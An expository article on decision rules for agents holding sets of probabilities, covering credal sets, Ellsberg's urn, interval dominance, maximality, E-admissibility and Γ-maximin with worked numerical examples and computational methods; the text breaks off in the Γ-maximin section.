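# Decision rules for AI agents with imprecise probabilities and indeterminate outcomes

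## Sets of probabilities and the decisions they leave open

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Its *options* are the acts or plans open to it, and the *states* are the ways the world might be that affect how those options turn out. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own aims. In the standard account, Bayesianism, the agent has one probability distribution over the states. It multiplies an option's utility in each state by the probability of that state, adds the products to get the option's *expected utility*, and picks the option with the highest sum.

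In the theory of imprecise probabilities, an agent that cannot justify a single probability distribution may hold a set of them and consider every member possible. Philosophers call this a *credal set*, and economists use the term *multiple priors*. A Bayesian agent is the special case in which the set has one member. When the set has more than one member, expected utility may not identify a best option, in which case the agent needs a further rule.

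### A two-state example

Suppose an agent that buys parts for a factory can accept or decline a contract that depends on deliveries from two suppliers. Accepting yields 55 units of utility if both deliver on time and −45 if either is late. Declining yields 0 either way. The payoffs come from a gamble that the philosopher Isaac Levi used to compare decision rules in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999).

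The agent uses its records to assign the first supplier a probability of 0.7 of being on time and the second a probability of 0.6. The records don't show whether the two run late on the same days. Let x be the probability that both are on time. If the second supplier is on time only on days when the first is too, x is 0.6. If their on-time days overlap as little as these probabilities allow, x is 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. Every value in between fits the records equally well, so the credal set has one distribution for each x from 0.3 to 0.6.

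The expected utility of accepting is

55x − 45(1 − x) = 100x − 45,

which is −15 at x = 0.3 and +15 at x = 0.6. The lowest expected utility that an option has anywhere in the credal set is its *lower expectation*, and the highest is its *upper expectation*. Accepting therefore has a lower expectation of −15 and an upper expectation of 15. For declining, both are 0.

The agent has no evidence that the suppliers' delays are independent. If it assumed they were, x would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, accepting would be worth −3, and the agent would decline. But accepting is the better option if x is above 0.45, which takes only a mild tendency for the suppliers to be late together, and the records give no more reason to assume independence than to assume such a tendency.

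### Reasons to refuse a single number

A Bayesian will usually give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for an untossed coin of unknown bias, relying on the record for the first and on symmetry for the second. The credal set for the tossed coin contains only values close to 0.5, while the set for the untossed coin may range from 0 to 1.

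Bayesians can answer that a single distribution does reflect how much evidence supports it, because one more head will barely change the probability for the familiar coin but will change it a good deal for the untried one. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, discusses the same contrast with urns and grants that a Bayesian can capture the weight of evidence in ways like this. He objects that this weight then makes no difference to choice, because a Bayesian remains indifferent between betting on the two coins at equal stakes.

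Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting, as when an agent consults experts who disagree. Averaging their probabilities may produce an opinion that none of them holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which one expert assigns events X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another assigns them 2/3 each, and both consider the events independent. Averaging gives each event a probability of 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both happening would be 1/4. But the experts' probabilities for both happening are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. The averaged opinion therefore treats the events as correlated, which both experts reject. A credal set avoids this by keeping the two opinions as separate members. A wide set can thus come from little evidence or from a lot of conflicting evidence, and its width alone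 isn't enough to tell which.

A single probability also makes it hard to stay out of a bet. If one side of a bet has an expected value of e, the other side has −e, so an agent that accepts any bet with a nonnegative expectation must accept at least one side. The statistician Peter Walley used two prices instead. The lower expectation is the highest price at which the agent will buy a bet, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it will sell. For a bet that pays 1 if the untried coin lands heads, those prices are 0 and 1, and at any price between them the agent neither buys nor sells.

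The best-known argument for credal sets is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. The agent chooses between bets I and II, and then separately between bets III and IV. Each bet pays 100 units for a win and nothing for a loss.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning | Expected utility |
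|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 66.7 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 33.3 to 100 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 66.7 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, blue and yellow, someone who maximises expected utility prefers I to II only if r > b. They prefer IV to III only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No distribution satisfies both conditions, so no Bayesian has both preferences.

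An agent with a credal set can make these choices without contradicting itself. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, observed that each bet in each pair has the higher expected utility under some distribution in the set, and he held that the agent need not use the same distribution for both choices. An agent that dislikes unknown odds may then take I in one choice and IV in the other.

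Bet IV is also a reason to keep the whole set of distributions and not just the bounds on each color's probability. In every distribution in the set, b + y = 2/3, so the probability of drawing blue or yellow is exactly 2/3. The bounds alone, which put each color between 0 and 2/3, would allow that probability to be anything from 0 to 1.

Some later experiments, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found Ellsberg's pattern less often than the earlier literature suggested. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) attribute the pattern to suspicion. Someone who offers a bet probably has an advantage, and a Bayesian who includes that in a model of the game can make the same choices. The urn is good evidence that people can make such choices without being confused, but it does not show that anyone has to make them.

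### The precise Bayesian's reply

A Bayesian can grant that the agent does not know which distribution is right and still ask for weights. Let the agent give each distribution p in the set a weight μ(p), with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of an event X is then

p\*(X) = Σ μ(p) p(X),

and p\* is an ordinary distribution. Uncertainty about probabilities has collapsed into probability. In the suppliers' case, put weight w on x = 0.6 and the rest on x = 0.3. The averaged probability that both deliver is 0.3 + 0.3w, and accepting is worth 30w − 15. The agent accepts if w is above one half and declines if it is below. In Ellsberg's urn, equal weights on all 61 possible numbers of blue balls give blue an average probability of 1/3, the same as red, and the agent is indifferent within each pair of bets.

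On this view, any choice of weights is better than none. With weights, the agent can compare every pair of options, and its choices in different problems are consistent because they all maximise expected utility under the same distribution. Jon Williamson (2010) argued that an agent without such a distribution faces paralysis. He later (2014) added a regress argument. If a probability of 0.42 is too exact for the evidence, the endpoints of an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 seem too exact as well, and using a set of sets would only raise the same problem again. He recommends stopping at a single distribution.

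The regress argument has some force against anyone who treats a credal set as an exact description of belief, but less against someone who treats it as a model and adds only as much detail as the decision requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes the second approach. The suppliers' figures of 0.7 and 0.6 are themselves estimates. If the decision depended on them, the agent could widen the set a little and check again.

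The demand for weights raises the harder question of where the weights come from. Adam Elga (2010) imagined a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There is no symmetry to help us assign a probability that the next object is toothpaste. Even where equal weights look natural, they depend on how one describes the quantity. Jacob Chandler (2014) made this point with a variable and its inverse, and climate science has such a pair in the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Suppose the time is between 1 and 2 hours and the rate is 1 divided by the time. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a 1/2 chance that it is under an hour and a half, but spreading probability evenly over the rate gives a 2/3 chance.

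The arithmetic of the collapse is therefore right, but it assumes that the agent has weights. If the agent has evidence for them, such as a log of days on which both suppliers were late, it should use that evidence, and the credal set will shrink. Without such evidence, whether the agent accepts depends entirely on w, and it has no basis for choosing w. A Bayesian may still think that an arbitrary answer, applied consistently, is better than an open question. That view is defensible as a guide to action, but it is a weak reason for saying that the agent has learned which distribution is right.

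Credal sets make forecasts harder to grade. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome, and it is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only by stating the probability it really holds. Strictly proper rules exist for single probabilities, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved that no rule whose score is a single number can be strictly proper for imprecise ones. Anyone who wants to reward an agent for reporting its set honestly therefore cannot use the standard method for precise forecasts.

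### Uncertainty, imprecision and indeterminate outcomes

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. The coin shows either heads or tails, and the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5. This is ordinary uncertainty about a determinate outcome, and one probability distribution is enough to represent it.

If the covered coin has an unknown bias, the outcome is still determinate, but the agent's probabilities are imprecise because it has no grounds for any particular probability.

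Finally, suppose that nobody tosses the coin, and the agent asks how it would have landed. Perhaps there is no fact about that. If so, the outcome itself is indeterminate, and examining the coin more closely will not help. The usual theory does not allow for this. Levi assumed that an option and a state together fix exactly one outcome. Calculating expected utility requires this assumption, because without a single outcome in each state there is no single utility to multiply by the state's probability.

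Levi also distinguished two ways of having a set of probabilities. He called a probability judgment *imprecise* if the agent is committed to one exact distribution but cannot identify it. He called it *indeterminate* if the agent recognises several distributions as permissible, perhaps from what he described as "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence warrants no single one.

Levi calls an agent's probabilities imprecise when it has one distribution but cannot identify it, and indeterminate when it has several permissible distributions. Most of the field uses "imprecise" for both. Levi's indeterminacy concerns the agent's probabilities, not outcomes, but the distinction still affects choice. In Ellsberg's urn problem, an agent whose probabilities are imprecise in Levi's sense must still choose as if it had a single distribution, so if it takes bet I over II, it must take III over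 IV. An agent with indeterminate probabilities does not have to.

### Why expected utility no longer settles the choice

With one distribution, each option has one expected utility, so any two options can be ranked or tied. With a credal set, an option has an expected utility for each distribution in the set, and the resulting rankings can conflict. Declining the suppliers' contract is better for every x below 0.45, and accepting is better for every x above it, so an agent that follows the rule "maximise expected utility" will choose differently depending on which distribution it uses.

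This is different from a tie. Suppose the customer pays 1 unit more in either state. Accepting is now worth 100x − 44, which ranges from −14 to 16, so the rankings still conflict. If the agent had been indifferent, the extra unit would have made it prefer accepting. Philosophers call options related in this way incomparable.

Sometimes the set settles the choice. If the loss from a late delivery were 20 instead of 45, accepting would be worth 75x − 20. That is at least 2.5 for every x from 0.3 to 0.6, so accepting would beat declining under every distribution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice of one option over another "objectively rational" when its expected utility is at least as high under each distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" when its minimum expected utility over the set is at least as high. In the original contract, neither choice is objectively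 rational. An agent that compares minimums declines, since accepting has a minimum of −15 and declining has a minimum of 0. But comparing minimums is an assumption added to the credal set and utilities. An agent with the same set and utilities that compared maximums would accept.

When critics object that credal sets lead to paralysis, defenders reply that the sets are meant to represent incomparability. That is fair as an account of belief, but it doesn't help an agent with a deadline, because letting the deadline pass amounts to declining. Some rules, such as interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, only eliminate options. Others, such as Γ-maximin and the rules of Levi and of Gärdenfors and Sahlin, go on to pick one.

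Much of this work goes back to a handful of authors:

- Levi (1974), in *On indeterminate probabilities*, gave an early statement of his case for representing belief by a set of permissible distributions.
- Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, rejected the unique distribution and added a measure of how reliable each distribution is.
- Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that reached print in 1989, derived the ranking of options by their minimum expected utility from axioms about preference.
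- Walley, in his book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), built a general theory of statistics on lower and upper expectations and defended maximality as the test of which options an agent may choose.

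## Ruling out options by interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

An agent with a credal set can often discard some options even when it cannot identify a best one. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility are three rules for doing this. They use different standards for rejecting an option when the credal set has more than one member, but all three keep exactly the options with the highest expected utility when it has only one.

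E_p(a) is the expected utility of option a under a distribution p in the credal set, and L(a) and U(a) are the lower and upper expectations of a.

- Interval dominance rejects b if some option a has L(a) > U(b).
- Maximality rejects b if some single option a has E_p(a) > E_p(b) for every p in the credal set.
- E-admissibility keeps b only if there is at least one p in the credal set for which E_p(b) ≥ E_p(a) for every option a. The E stands for "expectation".

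Below, one option *beats* another if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the credal set. Let a − b be a bet that pays, in each state, what a pays minus what b pays. If the credal set includes its boundary, a beats b exactly when L(a − b) > 0.

### A coin and six options

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares the rules using a coin whose chance of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent has six options.

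| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 |

Each option's expected utility is linear in p, so its lowest and highest values are at the endpoints, p = 0.28 and p = 0.70. No option pays at least as much as another on both heads and tails, so the payoffs alone don't rule out any option.

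The highest lower expectation in the table is 2.35, for option 5. Only option 4 has an upper expectation below that, at 2.30, so interval dominance rejects option 4 and leaves options 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

**Maximality.** Option 5 also beats option 4 on this test, since 2.35 − (3 − 2.5p) = 2.5p − 0.65, which is at least 0.05. Option 1 beats option 6, because 4p − (4.4p − 0.3) = 0.3 − 0.4p, and this is still 0.02 at p = 0.70. Nothing beats option 1, 2 or 3, because each has the highest expected utility of all six for some p. Option 5 survives too:

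- It is at least as good as option 1 when p is at most 0.5875.
- It is at least as good as option 2 when p is at least 0.4125.
- It is at least as good as option 3 when p is at most 0.35.
- It is better than option 4 throughout, and better than option 6 when p is below about 0.60.

So no single option beats it, and maximality leaves 1, 2, 3 and 5.

**E-admissibility.** Option 2 has the highest expected utility when p is below 0.4, option 3 when p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when p is above 2/3. Option 5 does at least as well as option 2 only when p is at least 0.4125, and at least as well as option 3 only when p is at most 0.35. No p meets both conditions, so E-admissibility leaves options 1, 2 and 3.

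### Why each rule is stricter than the one before

The sets of surviving options in this example are nested, and Troffaes proves that they always are. Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance.

Suppose first that b is E-admissible. Then b has the highest expected utility under some distribution p. No option does better than b under that p, so no option does better than b under every distribution, and b is maximal.

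Now suppose that interval dominance rejects b, so that L(a) > U(b) for some a. For every p in the credal set,

E_p(b) ≤ U(b) < L(a) ≤ E_p(a).

So a beats b, and maximality rejects b as well. An option that maximality keeps must therefore survive interval dominance.

Option 6 is a counterexample to the converse. Its range, from 0.932 to 2.78, overlaps almost completely with option 1's, from 1.12 to 2.80. But option 1 is lowest at p = 0.28, while option 6 is highest at p = 0.70. Interval dominance compares these two values as if p could differ between the options. Maximality compares the options at the same p, and it rules out option 6 because option 1 is better at every p.

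To rule out b in favor of a, interval dominance requires L(a) − U(b) to be positive, while maximality requires only that L(a − b) be positive. The first quantity is never larger than the second. With option 1 as a and option 6 as b, the two quantities are −1.66 and 0.02. The gap can be large when two options share a source of uncertainty, because that uncertainty widens both ranges but cancels out of the difference a − b.

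### An option that is never best

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. If a does not beat b, then b is at least as good as a under some distribution. Since a is the only alternative to b, b is therefore E-admissible.

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are three or more options. Option 5, for example, is better than option 3 at p = 0.3 and better than option 2 at p = 0.5, so neither is better than it under every distribution. But no single distribution makes option 5 the best of all the options, so it is maximal but not E-admissible. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe maximality as a local criterion, since it compares two options without regard to the others, and E-admissibility as a global one.

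*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) gives a simpler case with two states. One option pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, another pays 0 and 1, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75. The better of the first two options is always worth at least 0.5, so the third is never best. But each of the first two is worth only 0.25 at one end of the range, so neither beats the third across the whole range.

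The argument for ruling out option 5, as E-admissibility does, is that an agent with precise probabilities would never choose it, whatever value of p it held. If the credal set is a set of permissible opinions, as Levi thought, it is natural to require that a choice be best according to at least one of them.

The case for maximality is that an agent can know that some other option is better than option 5 without knowing which one. At p = 0.28, option 1 is worth 1.76 less than option 2, and at p = 0.70, option 2 is worth 1.60 less than option 1. Option 3 can fall short of the best option by as much as 0.60, but option 5 never falls short by more than 0.53. E-admissibility therefore rejects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall and keeps two whose shortfalls can be about three times as large. Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lower expectations, would choose option 5.

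If the agent can choose only from the six options as they stand, this is a good reason not to discard option 5 at the screening stage, although an agent that accepts Levi's requirement will still discard it.

However, maximality is awkward too, because it rejects option 4 only when option 5 is available. No other option beats option 4, which is better than option 3 when p is below 2/7 and better than option 2 when p is above 2/3. E-admissibility rejects option 4 whether or not option 5 is available.

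Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. For each rival, a maximal option has some distribution under which it does at least as well. The rule keeps the option if these distributions can be chosen to lie within a certain distance of one another, and the agent sets this tolerance. If we measure distance by the difference in the chance of heads, option 5 needs a tolerance of 0.4125 − 0.35 = 0.0625. At zero tolerance the rule is E-admissibility, and at a high enough tolerance it is maximality.

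They also measure how much of the credal set favors an E-admissible option. Within the coin's range, option 3 is best over a stretch of about 0.27, option 2 over 0.12 and option 1 over only 0.03, so option 1 barely qualifies. The agent still can't conclude that option 1 is unlikely to be best, because it has no probabilities over the values of p.

### If the agent may randomise

Suppose the agent can let a random device choose for it. The device selects option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80%. The expected payoff is

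- 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the coin lands heads, and
- 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if it lands tails.

The lottery is worth 2.4 whatever p is, which is 0.05 more than option 5. Any lottery over these two options that gives option 2 a probability between about 11.7% and 23.3% beats option 5 throughout the credal set.

Troffaes concludes that perhaps option 5 should not count as optimal. This kind of argument does not apply to an E-admissible option, which is best under some p. No lottery over the other options can have a higher expected utility under that p, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of theirs.

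So if lotteries are available as options, maximality rejects option 5 too. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility then agree in general, provided that the credal set is closed and convex. A set is *closed* if it includes its boundary, and *convex* if it includes every weighted average of its members. Schervish and colleagues also prove this result, and show that if an option is not best under any distribution in such a set, some lottery over the E-admissible options beats it.

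If the credal set is not convex, an option can fail to be E-admissible even though no lottery beats it at every probability in the set. Suppose the set contained only p = 0.28 and p = 0.70, the opinions of two experts. Option 2 would be best at the first value and option 1 at the second, so option 3 would not be E-admissible. But no lottery could beat option 3 at both values, because it would then also beat option 3 at every p in between, and option 3 is the best of the six at p = 0.5.

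A lottery over E-admissible options is not always E-admissible. Jansen and colleagues show that a lottery is E-admissible only if all the options in it are best under the same distribution. Options 2 and 3 tie for best at p = 0.4, and options 1 and 3 tie for best at p = 2/3, so any lottery over either pair is E-admissible. Options 1 and 2 are never both best, so no lottery over that pair is E-admissible. For example, an even lottery over them is worth 2 whatever p is, while option 3 is worth at least 2.28.

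The argument against option 5 also requires the device to have known odds and a result that is independent of the coin. If the device were more likely to select option 2 when the coin was about to land heads, the lottery would no longer be worth 2.4 on heads. An agent that lacks such a device or must commit to a single plan in advance cannot use this argument to reject option 5.

### Where comparing pairs still falls short

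Schervish and colleagues show that, even when lotteries are available, an agent cannot always replace E-admissibility with comparisons between pairs of options if part of the credal set's boundary is missing.

Their example has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
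| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| g | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

The credal set contains the distributions in which p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁, except that p₂ may equal 2p₁ only if p₁ is above 0.2.

E-admissibility rejects option g because g is never best. If p₁ is at most 0.2, then p₂ is below 2p₁, so g is worth less than 0.2 and f is better. If p₁ is above 0.2, then g is worth at most 0.2 and h is better.

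But no lottery over f and h beats g. Option f alone does not, because f and g are both worth 0.2 at (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Any lottery that gives h a chance is worth less than 0.2 whenever p₁ is below 0.2, while g can be worth almost 0.2 there. At (0.1, 0.19, 0.71), for instance, g is worth 0.19 and an even lottery over f and h is worth 0.15. So g is maximal even with every lottery available.

Adding the single distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the credal set makes g E-admissible, because all three options are worth 0.2 under it. The maximal options are the same with or without this distribution. Two credal sets can therefore yield the same pairwise comparisons but different E-admissible options.

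This matters more for the theory than for most applications. Limits such as "at least 0.28" define a closed credal set, so the problem does not arise. It can arise from strict judgments, such as "rain is more probable than snow", which exclude equality.

### Computing the rules

The coin needs only two values of p, but with many states an agent needs a systematic method. A *linear program* finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum when the constraints are weighted sums too, and standard software solves large ones quickly. If linear constraints describe the credal set, then L(a) is the answer to this program:

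minimise Σ p(s) a(s) over all p, subject to Σ p(s) = 1, p(s) ≥ 0 and the constraints of the credal set.

Here s runs over the states, a(s) is the payoff of option a in state s, and the probabilities p(s) are the unknowns. Maximising the same sum gives U(a).

*Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) sets out a method for each rule. For interval dominance, the agent computes each option's lower expectation and finds the highest. It then computes the upper expectation of each other option and rejects any whose upper expectation is below that value. No other comparisons are necessary, because an upper expectation that is below any lower expectation is also below the highest one.

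For maximality, the agent minimises the expected value of a − b over the credal set for each ordered pair of options, and rejects b if the minimum is positive. For E-admissibility, it keeps b if a single distribution in the set satisfies E_p(b) ≥ E_p(a) for every other option a. *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) describes essentially the same test.

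| Rule | Linear programs for n options | For 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 2n − 1 | 199 |
| Maximality | at most n² − n | at most 9,900 |
| E-admissibility | n, each with n − 1 extra constraints | 100 |

E-admissibility requires solving fewer optimization problems than maximality, though each one is larger. Kikuti and colleagues note that researchers had tended to expect the opposite, because E-admissibility does not reduce to pairwise comparisons.

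They illustrate the methods with three states whose probabilities lie between 0.10 and 0.35, between 0.20 and 0.40, and between 0.35 and 0.65. There are five options:

| Option | Payoffs in the three states | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| B | 0, 5, 8 | 4.3 | 6.45 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 6, 4, 4 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| E | 2, 6, 5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

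Interval dominance rules out only D, whose upper expectation is below 5. Maximality also rules out E. The minimum expected value of B − E is 0.05, at the distribution (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), so B has a higher expectation than E under every distribution in the set, even though their ranges overlap. A, B and C are E-admissible because A is best at (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), B at (0.10, 0.25, 0.65) and C at (0.32, 0.20, 0.48).

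Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, reduce the number of comparisons needed to find the maximal options by sorting the options first. The agent picks any one distribution in the credal set and ranks the options by their expected utility under it. The top option is E-admissible and therefore maximal. Each other option only has to be compared with those ranked above it, because an option that does worse under this distribution cannot beat it. For n options, this takes between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2 linear programs. In the coin example, ranking the options at p = 0.6 and working down from the top takes 12 comparisons, while checking every ordered pair would take 30.

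Each program can also stop early, because the agent needs only the sign of L(a − b) to tell whether a beats b. Once it finds one distribution under which a is no better than b, it can conclude that a does not beat b.

Since interval dominance takes little computation and never rejects a maximal option, Troffaes suggested applying it first and then applying maximality or E-admissibility to the remaining options. This gives the same result as applying the stricter rule to all the options. An option that interval dominance rejects is not best under any probability in the set, so removing it does not change which options are E-admissible. If the removed option beat another option, whatever beats the removed option also beats the other one, so maximality still rejects it.

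Screening options by interval dominance before testing for maximality may not save time. Nakharutai and colleagues tried it on random problems with up to 64 states and 256 options. Screening helped an algorithm that checks each option with one large linear program, but not the two that compare options in pairs. Their own method, which sorts the options first, was the fastest in every scenario when used without screening.

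A preliminary screen is therefore most useful when the later programs are large and many options are clearly poor. This is often true of E-admissibility, where discarding an option removes its program and one constraint from every other program, although these benchmarks did not measure that case. The screen is also useful if the agent needs the lower and upper expectations anyway. If the agent needs only the maximal options, it should sort the options and skip the screen.

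A judgment of independence can prevent the agent from using these methods as they stand. If two events are independent and neither has a precise probability, the probability of both is a product of unknowns, so the programs are no longer linear. For such cases, Kikuti and colleagues use multilinear programs, which are harder to solve.

Some models report only a range of expected outcomes for each option. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) lists interval dominance and maximality among the ways to decide when a risk model gives such ranges. The ranges are enough for interval dominance, but maximality also requires the model to evaluate each pair of options under the same distribution. If a designer wants the agent to use maximality or E-admissibility, the model has to keep the distributions as well as the ranges.

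### What a screen guarantees

With finitely many options, none of the three rules can reject every option. Under any distribution in the credal set, at least one option has the highest expected utility, and that option survives all three rules.

When interval dominance or maximality rejects an option, the agent can name an alternative with higher expected utility under every distribution in its credal set. When E-admissibility rejects an option, some alternative is better under each distribution, but it may not be the same one each time, as with option 5. These comparisons cover only distributions in the credal set. If the coin's real chance of heads were 0.80, option 6 would be worth 3.22 and option 1 would be worth 3.20, so the agent would have been wrong to reject option 6.

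A bet is favorable if the agent would accept it and reject doing nothing. Schervish and colleagues show that under maximality or E-admissibility, no finite collection of favorable bets can lose in every state. If one did, its expected utility would be negative under any distribution in the set, so at least one of the bets would have negative expected utility and would not be favorable. The same proof works for interval dominance, because all three rules agree when the alternative is a fixed payoff of 0.

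A rejected option stays rejected when the credal set is narrowed. In the coin example, the remaining options change with the range of p as follows.

| Range of p | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | all six | all six | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the agent can find evidence that p is between 0.45 and 0.60, it no longer matters which rule it uses. Without such evidence, a screen gives no basis for choosing among the survivors. They are not tied, and choosing among them at random can lead to a large shortfall, as with options 1 and 2. A screen may also remove nothing, as in the suppliers' contract, where each option is better under some distributions, so all three rules keep both.

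## Choosing one option by Γ-maximin, by Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule or by Levi's

Screening can leave several options when the agent can carry out only one. In the example of the coin whose chance of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.70, E-admissibility leaves options 1, 2 and 3, and maximality leaves option 5 as well. Γ-maximin picks option 5, which pays 2.35 whatever happens. Levi's rule picks option 3, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule can pick either, depending on how much evidence the agent requires before it takes a value of p into account.

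### Ranking options by their lowest expectation

Γ-maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation. Γ is a statisticians' symbol for the set of distributions. Each option has a single lower expectation, so the rule orders the options completely, and the order of any two doesn't depend on which others are available.

Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for it to choose in this way. In their framework, an *act* leads to a lottery with known odds in each state, and a *constant act* leads to the same lottery in every state. A *mixture* of two acts gives, in each state, the result of one act with some fixed probability and the result of the other act otherwise. They make these assumptions:

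- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** If f has at least as good a result as g in every state, the agent finds f at least as good as g.
- **Certainty-independence.** The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
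- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

Certainty-independence weakens the independence axiom of expected utility theory by restricting it to mixtures with constant acts. An agent that uses Γ-maximin can violate the full axiom, which applies to mixtures with any act.

The agent prefers option 5 to option 3 because its lower expectation is 2.35, against 2.28 for option 3. Suppose there is a 20% chance that whichever option it picks will be replaced. If the replacement is a fixed payment of 1, the lower expectations become 2.08 and 2.024, and option 5 is still ahead. Suppose instead that the replacement is option 2, which pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. The mixture with option 3 then has an expectation of 2.4 whatever p is, while the mixture with option 5 has an expectation of 2.68 − 0.8p, which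 is lowest at p = 0.70, where it is 2.12. The agent now prefers the mixture with option 3, even though both mixtures include the same 20% chance of option 2.

Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the full independence axiom ignores hedging. Option 2 pays well on tails, where option 3 pays less, so in a mixture each offsets the other's low payoff. A fixed payment cannot hedge anything, so they require independence only for mixtures with constant acts.

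Uncertainty aversion means that an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Take an urn of 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. A bet that pays 100 units if a red ball is drawn has a lower expectation of 0, and so does the same bet on black. An even mixture of the two bets wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so its lower and upper expectations are both 50. An agent that ranked options by their upper expectations would violate the axiom, because it would value each bet at 100 and the mixture at 50.

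Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the five assumptions exactly when it ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. If the agent also strictly prefers at least one act to another, only one such set represents its preferences.

The proof starts with constant acts, where the axioms reduce to the usual ones for lotteries and yield a utility function. Every other act is as good as some constant act, and its value is defined as that constant act's utility. Certainty-independence implies that adding a fixed amount to an act's utility in every state adds the same amount to its value, and that doubling its utilities doubles its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of two acts' combined payoffs is at least the sum of their separate values. For instance, options 2 and 3 have values of 1.20 and 2.28, which add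 up to 3.48, while their combined expected payoff is 6 − 3p, which is never below 3.90. Finally, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that for each act there is a distribution under which that act's expectation equals its value and no other act's expectation is below its own value, and these distributions together give the set.

Because it uses lotteries, this framework assumes that the agent already has access to known odds. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later gave axioms for the same rule in a setting where acts lead directly to outcomes.

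The theorem derives the set of probabilities from the agent's preferences, not from its evidence. An agent whose evidence allows any p from 0.28 to 0.70 still satisfies every axiom if it ranks options by their minimums over the range 0.40 to 0.60. The axioms therefore support comparing minimums, but they do not determine how much of the range allowed by the evidence the agent should use.

### An option that no distribution recommends

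Option 5 is not E-admissible, so Γ-maximin picks an option that the agent would not choose if it knew p, whatever the value of p. The same happens in the three-option example from Schervish and colleagues, where Γ-maximin picks the fixed payoff of 0.4.

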